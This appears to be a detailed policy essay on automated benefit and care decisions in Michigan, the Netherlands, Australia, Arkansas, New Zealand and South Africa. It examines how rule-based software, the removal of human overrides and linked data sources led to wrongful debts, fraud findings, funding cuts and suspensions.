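Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged wages, but went further and accused people of fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began handling claims in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the most detailed account and describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS ran on logic trees, which are sequences of fixed questions that each lead to the next step.

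When an employer's wage report didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If she didn't answer, the logic tree produced a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. The program produced these findings even though fraud requires intent, which it had no way to determine.

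MiDAS then issued notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the system sent a demand for payment with interest and arranged to intercept her tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. Staff could carry out most of these steps themselves, but used the same logic trees.

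Treating silence as fraud by default would have produced many false findings even if MiDAS had assessed every answer correctly. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 committed fraud and 700 did not, and 40% of each group don't reply. The rule then produces 120 correct findings and 280 wrong ones, so 70% of these findings are wrong. The error rate among people who don't reply is the proportion of them who are innocent, so it would be higher if innocent people were less likely than guilty people to see the questionnaire.

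Many people had good reason to miss the agency's questionnaire, because they had stopped claiming benefits. The agency posted Patti Jo Cahoo's to her online account in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended. She didn't reply, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and neglecting its letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved house. Her case record shows that the system changed the case's status several times within seconds, outside office hours. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS couldn't distinguish mistakes from fraud.

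Answering a notice on time did not always prevent collection. Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014 saying that he owed US$19,910, and he protested through the agency's website before the deadline. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it reviewed the information he had sent, found that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court recounts this history in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

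The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a second opinion in the Cahoo case from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An agency lawyer had earlier advised against the logic trees, but managers ignored him. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system is not allowed to make a fraud determination. She replied that the agency had searched the manuals and found no such limit.

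The best-known figure for how often MiDAS was wrong, 93%, comes from a first review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the review covered 22,427 of them. The state's unemployment agency later completed a wider review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

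| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the cases. The 85% figure is the better estimate for fully automatic findings because it covers almost twice as many cases as the first review.

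A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Its own progress report from three months earlier gives reason to doubt this. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals at that stage involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter, as in Robodebt. Such an average can't show that someone worked in the weeks she claimed for. The progress report covered only cases with some staff involvement, so the two statements could both be true, but the agency often had no way of knowing who had been overpaid. It noted that employers were often reluctant to supply weekly figures. Claimants, who have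 no official power to demand those figures, presumably found them no easier to get.

In 2017, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to review the findings and to delay collection while a claimant appealed. The state also banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency began refunding US$20.8 million.

Claims for damages were much harder to win. Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state argued that they couldn't claim damages for a breach of the Michigan constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that they could. That October, the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported about 3,200 recipients, compared with roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused. The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard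 (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

Cahoo's separate case against individual officials failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity in 2023. It reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court didn't decide whether the notices met constitutional standards. Automatic letters can therefore give officials a legal defence even if the recipient never reads them.

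### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case is harder to describe as an automation failure, because software selected some of the parents for checks, but the law and officials ruined them. The tax authority paid parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance, and parents paid the rest. From 2013, it scored applications with a risk model trained on earlier cases, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of the scores. For part of the time the model was in use, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory.

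Debts came from the authority's reading of the law, not directly from a high score. Under that reading, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove she paid only €600 of her €1,000 share. She would have to repay the full €9,000. If the authority instead paid its usual 90% of the €9,600 that she could prove the nursery received, she would have to repay €360.

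Officials also made matters worse through decisions that did not involve the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all its customers. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017, in a case involving 232 families. Officials asked parents for more documents without saying which were missing, and labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. That label barred them from an ordinary repayment plan, so a family could face a demand for tens of thousands of euros at once.

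Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. By then, journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had exposed much of the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000. The number of parents it recognised as victims rose from about 26,000 to more than 40,000.

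The risk model's share of the harm is difficult to measure. The model could make some parents, particularly those without Dutch nationality, more likely to face an investigation. But it didn't set the amount they had to repay, and some families were harmed by investigations of childcare agencies that began without it. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, the biased model would still have discriminated, but a missing receipt would have cost a family hundreds of euros instead of thousands.

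### Did automation cause the harm?

Many people who have studied these cases blame policy and politics. Carney writes that researchers broadly agree about what was wrong with Robodebt but disagree about how much to attribute to law, bureaucracy or technology. In the title of an article Carney cites, the sociologist Paul Henman argues that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". Good evidence supports this view. The averaging rule would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had applied it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official summary, quotes the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, neither of which software can explain.

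Political hostility to claimants also made the scheme easier to defend. In remarks reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism" and noted that the evidence showed very little fraud in the welfare system. Carney, drawing on the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, writes that the reasons legal safeguards have failed in several countries include political enthusiasm for strict conditions on benefits, secret software, complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid.

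In Michigan, the agency controlled the logic trees, not the companies that built and managed the system. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended spreading earnings over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant provided credible figures. But it had also advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended and to make the accusation clear in the questionnaire. The agency rejected both protections. Its managers could have used much the same software less harmfully.

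But CSG's advice also contains some of the best evidence that automation mattered. The firm urged the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too severe. That reluctance was a form of discretion that protected claimants from a harsh policy. A manager who wants more fraud findings from 100 examiners has to persuade, train or discipline them, whereas with MiDAS the agency only had to write the logic tree.

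The review figures also suggest that leaving people out led to more wrong findings, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. Investigators may have prevented some mistakes, or the agency may have sent them cases with better evidence. Either way, a 44% reversal rate is far too high for the absence of people to explain all the harm.

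If Australia had told clerks to average everyone's income by hand, the debts would still have been unlawful, but the department would have issued them more slowly. Some clerks would have asked for payslips or told a supervisor that the figures made no sense. If the department had used software to find mismatches but made an officer obtain fortnightly wages before raising a debt, the woman in the averaging example would never have received a bill. In Australia and Michigan, then, the harm depended on a bad rule, and automation made the harm much larger. In the Netherlands, the repayment rule could have ruined a family even if an official had picked them by hand.

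The clearest thing automation added was scale. Australia raised 794,000 debts in about four years, or more than 500 a day. When a clerk misunderstands a rule, she harms the people whose files she handles, but a colleague may decide similar cases correctly. A programming error affects everyone with the same pattern of earnings, which makes it harder to notice because there are no correct decisions in similar cases to compare. An automated system can also be applied to past cases. A lawyer for Michigan told a court that the agency had used MiDAS to reassess claims from the six years before it was introduced, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

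Automation also sped up the process, but mainly within the agency. MiDAS could close a pending case in seconds, while Bauserman waited more than nine months for somebody to consider his protest. Collection was tightly coupled to the fraud finding, so the agency took his tax refund before anyone had looked at his evidence. Slack in the process helps only if the person who has the time also knows that something is wrong. Cahoo had a year between the questionnaire and the finding, but the delay didn't help her because she wasn't reading the messages. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem with the 97 emails they received before the market opened.

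The third addition, a shifted burden of proof, is the one most closely tied to staffing costs. An agency that has to prove every debt needs an officer for every case, while one that presumes the debt needs officers only for the people who object. This presumption let the Australian and Michigan agencies act on hundreds of thousands of mismatches without hiring staff to investigate them. Critics who blame the policy and critics who blame the software are therefore partly describing the same decision. Agencies can shift the burden without automation, as Dutch officials did when they demanded proof of every payment, but they still need staff to request and read the documents.

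### Selecting claims for review in the UK

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, has been working on a more limited use of software. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told MPs about an AI system that would use details of past cases to pick out possible fraud. They discussed it alongside targeted case review, a programme in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes and fraud. In an evidence session published by the UK Parliament, officials said they had funding to continue the programme for another year and extend it to pension credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes.

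*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department introduced a machine learning model in 2021 to detect false claims for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants, and was still using it five years later. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, cited the case as a reason for departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

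Using a model to select claims for review is very different from using one to send bills. If an officer then examines each claim with an open mind, the officer decides the result, so this isn't automated decision-making in the sense of Robodebt or MiDAS. Selecting claims this way may also be a sensible use of staff time, since officers who choose claims at random will spend most of their day on people who have done nothing wrong.

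However, the Dutch risk model also only selected cases and left the formal decision to an official, yet it could still direct more investigations at people without Dutch nationality. The British model has a similar weakness because it learns from historical cases. If officers used to check one group more often, they will have found more errors in that group, and a model may learn to keep sending officers to check it. Tech Monitor reported that officials acknowledged to MPs that the system had some bias, but said it was still at an early stage.

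Comparing the selected claims with a random sample would help to reveal such a pattern. The department would still have to decide how to treat the people it selects. If payments continue during the review and the officer has to prove any overpayment, an eligible claimant selected by mistake has to spend some time on paperwork. If payments stop until she proves she is eligible, she may be unable to pay her rent.

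## What happens when officials cannot overrule the computer?

When software determines the outcome of a case, front-line officials lose discretion and much of it passes to the people who design the system. The public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples.

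In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant, reads her file and judges her case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the facts into a computer, and the program's questions largely determine the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

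Suppose a student gets a larger grant if she lives away from her parents, and she spends half of each week with them. A street-level official would ask her about it and decide. At the system level, a programmer has already decided, perhaps by comparing two registered addresses, and that choice settles every similar case in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw a benefit in officials no longer being able to favour or punish particular applicants. They also worried that system designers were making choices much like a legislature's without legislative supervision. Their account covers high-volume decisions made from forms, and they didn't extend it to work such as teaching.

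### How Australia sets funding for home care

Australia's Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025 and pays for nursing, cleaning and other help for older people who live at home. Ongoing care has eight funding levels, ranging from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. A trained assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue.

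Papers released under freedom of information law by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) explain that the funding algorithm works in three layers:

1. It identifies what the person can and can't do.
2. It considers how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar needs.

The published Aged Care Rules contain the first two layers but not the third, a set of regression equations that estimate how much each factor typically adds.

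An official called an assessment delegate then makes the legal decision, but must accept the level the algorithm sets. At a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. In Bovens and Zouridis's scheme, the interview is screen-level work and the funding decision is system-level.

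Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease can usually wash and dress himself but needs help on one morning in three. If the form asks what he can usually do, the accurate answer is that he manages alone. The assessor can describe the bad mornings in a free-text box, but Atkinson told the senators that the algorithm doesn't use those boxes. The assessor uses them to write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding. Her description can therefore affect how he spends the money, but not how much he gets.

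### How the government removed the override

Assessors could override the tool during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. A three-month national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The department used them to develop the algorithm and hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the data.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought that running any such system for a time before letting it affect funding would be prudent. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. It also noted gaps in the data. For example, fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression test, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking it, and few took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial.

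Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate hearing that "government" had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override. The department planned to explain the restriction to assessment organisations on 31 October 2025, the day before it took effect with the new programme.

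The software still has an override function. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, a difference of nearly A$8,000 a year. They must give a reason whenever they use it. The department told staff that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations it pays to do assessments. Law and management therefore do more than the software to keep assessors from changing the level.

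In its briefing notes, the department anticipated being asked how it could know the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. It planned to answer that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it. But trial data can help designers build an algorithm without showing that the finished version works without human correction. Taylor Fry had said explicitly that it did not examine this.

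### The case for consistency

Pugh defended the new system by telling senators that, under the old one, people with similar clinical needs often received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in health might explain part of that gap, though probably not all of it. Because money is limited, a generous assessor in one town can leave less for people elsewhere.

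Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as evidence that assessors had sometimes awarded too much. This is weaker evidence, since people may be unable to find a carer or may be saving the money in case they get worse.

The algorithm gives two people with identical answers the same level, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Assessors conduct around 24% of assessments by telephone, which makes it harder to notice an unsteady walk. The algorithm can also be consistently wrong. If the form doesn't account for fluctuating illnesses, everyone like the man with Parkinson's gets too low a level.

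An article on Open Forum and Aged Care Insite questions the tool's accuracy, arguing that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the results (Aged Care Insite). The errors don't necessarily compound, because those in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The article is more persuasive in noting that no studies have examined how well the combined assessments predict the services people use or how they fare. It adds that the government removed the override against expert advice, and that even an expert who helped design the system is unhappy (Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*).

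When assessments go wrong, the department has pointed to the information that assessors enter. The independent MP Monique Ryan said this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Bad answers can produce bad results, as Pugh had warned, but an assessor who has answered every question correctly and still thinks the level is wrong has no incorrect answer to fix.

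### Requests for review

An older person has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider the funding level. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The increase suggests that many more people now think their result is worth challenging. It doesn't measure how much less accurate decisions have become, because some of it may reflect a new programme with new rules and more publicity.

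The results of these reviews are hard to interpret. At the April hearing, Pugh said the department had finished 181 reviews and reached a different decision in 24, or 13%. By early June, according to Liao, it had finished 606:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

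The department had therefore changed the decision in 22% of all finished cases, but in 59% of the cases where it upheld or changed the decision. Neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a problem. Some people who received too little will also have been too ill or tired to ask.

A reviewer may be no freer than the assessor to use her own judgement, because the rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level and presumably bind her too. If so, she can correct a wrong answer or a procedural mistake, but she can't raise the man with Parkinson's to a higher level just because his accurate answers give a misleading picture.

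### The escalation pathway

The tool was particularly bad at identifying urgency in people with motor neurone disease, who can lose the ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years of diagnosis. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for them. It later added an escalation pathway for complex cases where funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs.

Under the escalation pathway, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This helps if an assessor misunderstood an answer or missed a diagnosis, but not if the answers are right and the formula gives too little weight to something or leaves it out. It may also tempt an assessor to record a man as more disabled than he is to get him the right amount of care. If many did so, the department would be using false answers to refine the algorithm. An open override,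 with a written reason, would at least keep the facts separate from any disagreement with the algorithm.

The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted clearer rights of appeal and a role for independent advocates. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, went further and introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the assessor used the tool, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment.

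Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reported on 6 July that senators had voted to restore the override. Aged Care Insite later reported that the bill had then stalled when the governing Labor Party moved to shut down debate.

### What the inquiries found

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the assessment tool among several problems that too often undermine the programme. The others included long waits, higher prices and the design of the charges that older people pay. Letting assessors override the tool wouldn't solve these other problems. A man whose assessor gets him the right funding level may still wait months for care or be unable to afford his share.

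The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result. The department also hadn't complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission on Robodebt. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

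The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both can be right, because the official meant that an expert with access to the equations could follow them, while the Ombudsman was concerned about people without that access. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

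The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to its escalation process. In its defence, it cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

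His investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often people received the wrong one. It therefore gives much stronger support to the complaint that people can't understand or correct the decisions than to the complaint that the decisions are usually wrong. Davy similarly argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that older people may still be unable to understand or contest a system that makes fewer errors.

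The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which is due in the first half of that year.

### Arkansas cuts home-care hours

A lawsuit in Arkansas exposed the kind of mistake that the Australian Ombudsman didn't look for. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of care. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could not change the result.

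Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had received 56 hours of care a week. After the change, the state cut this to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. The nurse who assessed her couldn't restore the hours. Colin Lecher told her story in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Some other people received more help than before, so the state could present the change as a fairer distribution, much as the Australian government did later.

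Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. While working on the case, they found that only about 60 of more than 280 questions affected the hours, and that small changes in a few answers could change them greatly. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but it made him appear to need less care.

The software also contained errors. The company that installed it used a version that did not account for diabetes. Another error, which affected people with cerebral palsy, produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. State officials hadn't noticed either error, and the algorithm's designer discovered one of them only when he had to explain the results for the lawsuit.

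In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred Arkansas from using the method because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. He did not decide whether a state may let an algorithm set people's hours, so an agency that properly announced the same formula and invited comments might have won.

If the nurses had kept an override, Dobbs's nurse could have restored her hours immediately. The nurse probably wouldn't have found the coding error, since she saw one patient at a time and had no access to the software. But if nurses had repeatedly overridden the results for people with cerebral palsy, the state would have had a strong clue about where to look. Australia's department says it monitors overrides to make sure that staff follow the rules, and it could also use those records to find cases in which the rules don't work.

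### Penalties without the required discretion

In Australian aged care, the law forbids officials from overriding the computer. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who don't meet their obligations, the law gave officials discretion, but the software did not account for it.

People on unemployment benefits usually have to look for jobs and attend appointments. If they repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason, they can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but the largely automated system continued as before, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

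The Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. According to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025), he said this probably had a "catastrophic impact" on vulnerable people. Some of these people might have lost their benefits even if an official had considered their circumstances. The fault was that no official considered them, so nobody can now be sure which payments should have continued.

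Parliament changed a rule, and nobody updated the software to match. The error affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but it required neither a bad formula nor a dishonest official. A street-level office can make the same mistake if a manager forgets to circulate a new instruction. But its staff may read about the change in a newspaper or hear about it from a claimant's lawyer, and one of them can start applying it, whereas the compliance system could not apply the new rule until a programmer changed the software.

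The Employment Department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, and later also suspended the smaller penalties because it couldn't be confident that the system followed the law. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) announced seven recommendations, including setting up processes to ensure lawful decisions and correcting automated errors quickly. The agencies accepted them. A second report on the cancellations followed in December, and the department accepted the recommendations that applied to it (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025)).

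Penalties resumed in October 2026. Adding an official to the process meets the legal objection only if she considers the person's circumstances before the payment stops. An official who has only a few seconds and a button marked "confirm" can't use the discretion the law gives her.

### Can the law let software use discretion?

The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for disabled Australians. Amendments passed in 2024 provided for a new way of setting a person's budget, in which an assessor records the person's needs and a prescribed method converts them into a dollar amount. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would not be able to adjust the computer-generated budgets, which would put the scheme's planners in much the same position as aged care assessors. Legislation in 2026 then addressed the automation of discretionary decisions.

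Governments have a legal reason to legislate on automated decisions. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive some of a taxpayer's interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the taxpayer couldn't rely on it. To avoid this kind of doubt, Australia's social security law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's secretary.

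A clause that settles who legally made a decision doesn't enable the program to take into account a fact it has no field for. Suppose the law says that an agency "may" cancel a disabled woman's funding if she misses a deadline, and she missed it because her carer had died. An official who knows this can decide to wait. A program can do the same only if its designers included bereavement as a reason, decided whether a carer counts as family, and gave her a way to report the death. They would be replacing the word "may" with a list of exceptions, and a woman whose reason wasn't on the list would need a person with the authority to add it.

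## How do errors spread between linked benefit systems?

Many benefit offices now take information directly from employers, banks and public databases. The official who hears from a claimant may control none of these sources, and her authority to make an exception is little help if the mistake is in a record she can't change. These links can make the offices tightly coupled, because a wrong entry stops a payment before anyone has questioned it. People in New Zealand, South Africa, Britain and the Indian state of Telangana have lost money or food in this way, though software was much more to blame in some of these places than in others.

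### New Zealand's missing winter payments

New Zealand's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* requires the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain benefits are still entitled to them. Parliament passed the law about five weeks after the government introduced it, and the checks began in March 2026. The ministry sends each person a form at least 20 working days before the deadline. It expects to check about 330,000 people a year.

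Software carries out only some of the steps, according to a guide from Work and Income, the Ministry of Social Development's benefits service (*Confirming your circumstances*), and a design paper from the ministry (*Mandatory Reviews*).

| What the person does | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|
| Confirms online that nothing has changed | Software continues the payment |
| Returns a paper form | Staff process it |
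| Reports a change | Staff process it |
| Asks for more time or an exemption | Staff decide |
| Doesn't respond by the deadline | Software stops the payment |

Suppose a retired man receives a pension, a disability allowance and the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating and is worth NZ$20.46 a week to a single person. The ministry reviews him because of the disability allowance, and he doesn't return the form about his disability costs. The law requires the ministry to suspend all his benefits except those on a list. His pension is on the list, but the winter payment isn't, so he loses his heating money.

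Nobody had intended to stop these payments. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) put the number of pensioners affected at 16,270, up from an earlier count of 14,862. The most the ministry owed any person was NZ$301.06, or nearly 15 weeks of payments. The ministry accepted responsibility for leaving the necessary clause out of the law. The software had applied the law correctly, and a clerk following the same list would have stopped the same payments.

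An employee's question could have stopped the error from spreading almost immediately. Winter payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April the employee asked why they had stopped for people under review. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that staff, claimants and MPs' offices raised the same problem over the next three months, and the ministry kept replying that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August. The ministry had handled each query as a separate case, much as Australia's government did with tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

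### The backlog behind the second failure

Another group of New Zealanders returned their forms and lost payments anyway. The ministry had expected about a third of those who responded to report a change, but around 80% did. People returned only about 46% of the reviews online. A routine software update also disrupted the emails notifying people of messages from the ministry, so more of them contacted staff directly.

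A queue like this can quickly use up the time people are given. Suppose 100 people return their forms every working day, 80 of those forms need a person to process them, and the ministry has enough staff to process 33 a day. The queue then grows by 47 forms a day. After 15 working days, it contains 705 forms, which is more than 21 days' work. Someone who receives her form that day and returns it at once will still be waiting when her 20 working days run out.

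The ministry told reporters that staff had not fully processed some responses in time (Oliver, 2026, *What's going on at the MSD?*). The automatic stop therefore seems to have depended on whether the ministry had finished processing a form, although the legal test was whether the person had complied. If the software had kept paying anyone whose form had arrived, the backlog would have delayed the ministry's paperwork without costing claimants anything.

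The ministry found that the backlog had led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, such as money towards rent. Some people were in both groups. The average repayment was NZ$390 for main benefits and NZ$140 for supplementary help. Some suspensions ended before the next payday and cost the person nothing. Staff had to check 51,000 files individually to produce these figures, because the ministry's ordinary reports couldn't show who it had harmed.

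The Public Service Association, the union representing the ministry's staff, blamed the failure on job cuts and "a rushed law change processed by real people" in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). It warned that more automation would make such mistakes larger. The staff shortage explains the queue, but people lost money because software stopped payments on schedule while the work that should have prevented this fell behind. The 2025 law lets the ministry skip a review if its automated system breaks down shortly before the deadline, but contains no equivalent exception for a backlog.

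Britain is introducing a similar process for Universal Credit. Homeless Link's *Universal Credit Automated Claimant Reviews* explains that claimants will receive an online task asking them to confirm their details, and that if they don't complete it, the department may suspend their payments and close their claims.

### Bank deposits and old records in South Africa

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month. Regulations issued in April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated the results of automated checks as final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The software checks applicants' bank accounts for income and compares their details with government databases.

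An ordinary favour can cost an applicant the grant:

1. A neighbour puts R700 into a woman's account and asks her to buy medicine for him.
2. The bank check finds a deposit above the grant's income limit of R624 a month.
3. The software counts the deposit as her income.
4. The social security agency refuses her grant for that month.

The bank's record is accurate, since R700 did arrive. The mistake comes at the third step, because a record of a deposit doesn't show whose money it is or whether she has to pay it back. Gaffley's examples are temporary loans and money received for someone else. An out-of-date entry in a government database can do similar damage, for instance by listing a man as receiving unemployment insurance that has run out. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that without human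 review the checks misread informal livelihoods. The agency could have stopped the error by asking the woman about the deposit before refusing her.

An appeal was unlikely to help. Appeals were online only, and the campaigners who challenged the regulations objected that people couldn't submit new evidence. In court, they cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and said that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Appeals would fail this often if the first decisions were nearly always right, but also if an appeal mostly repeated the original check.

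Gaffley writes that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the drop to the new application process. He probably overstates the software's effect, because the government also tightened the income limit in April 2022. About 8 million people receive the grant now.

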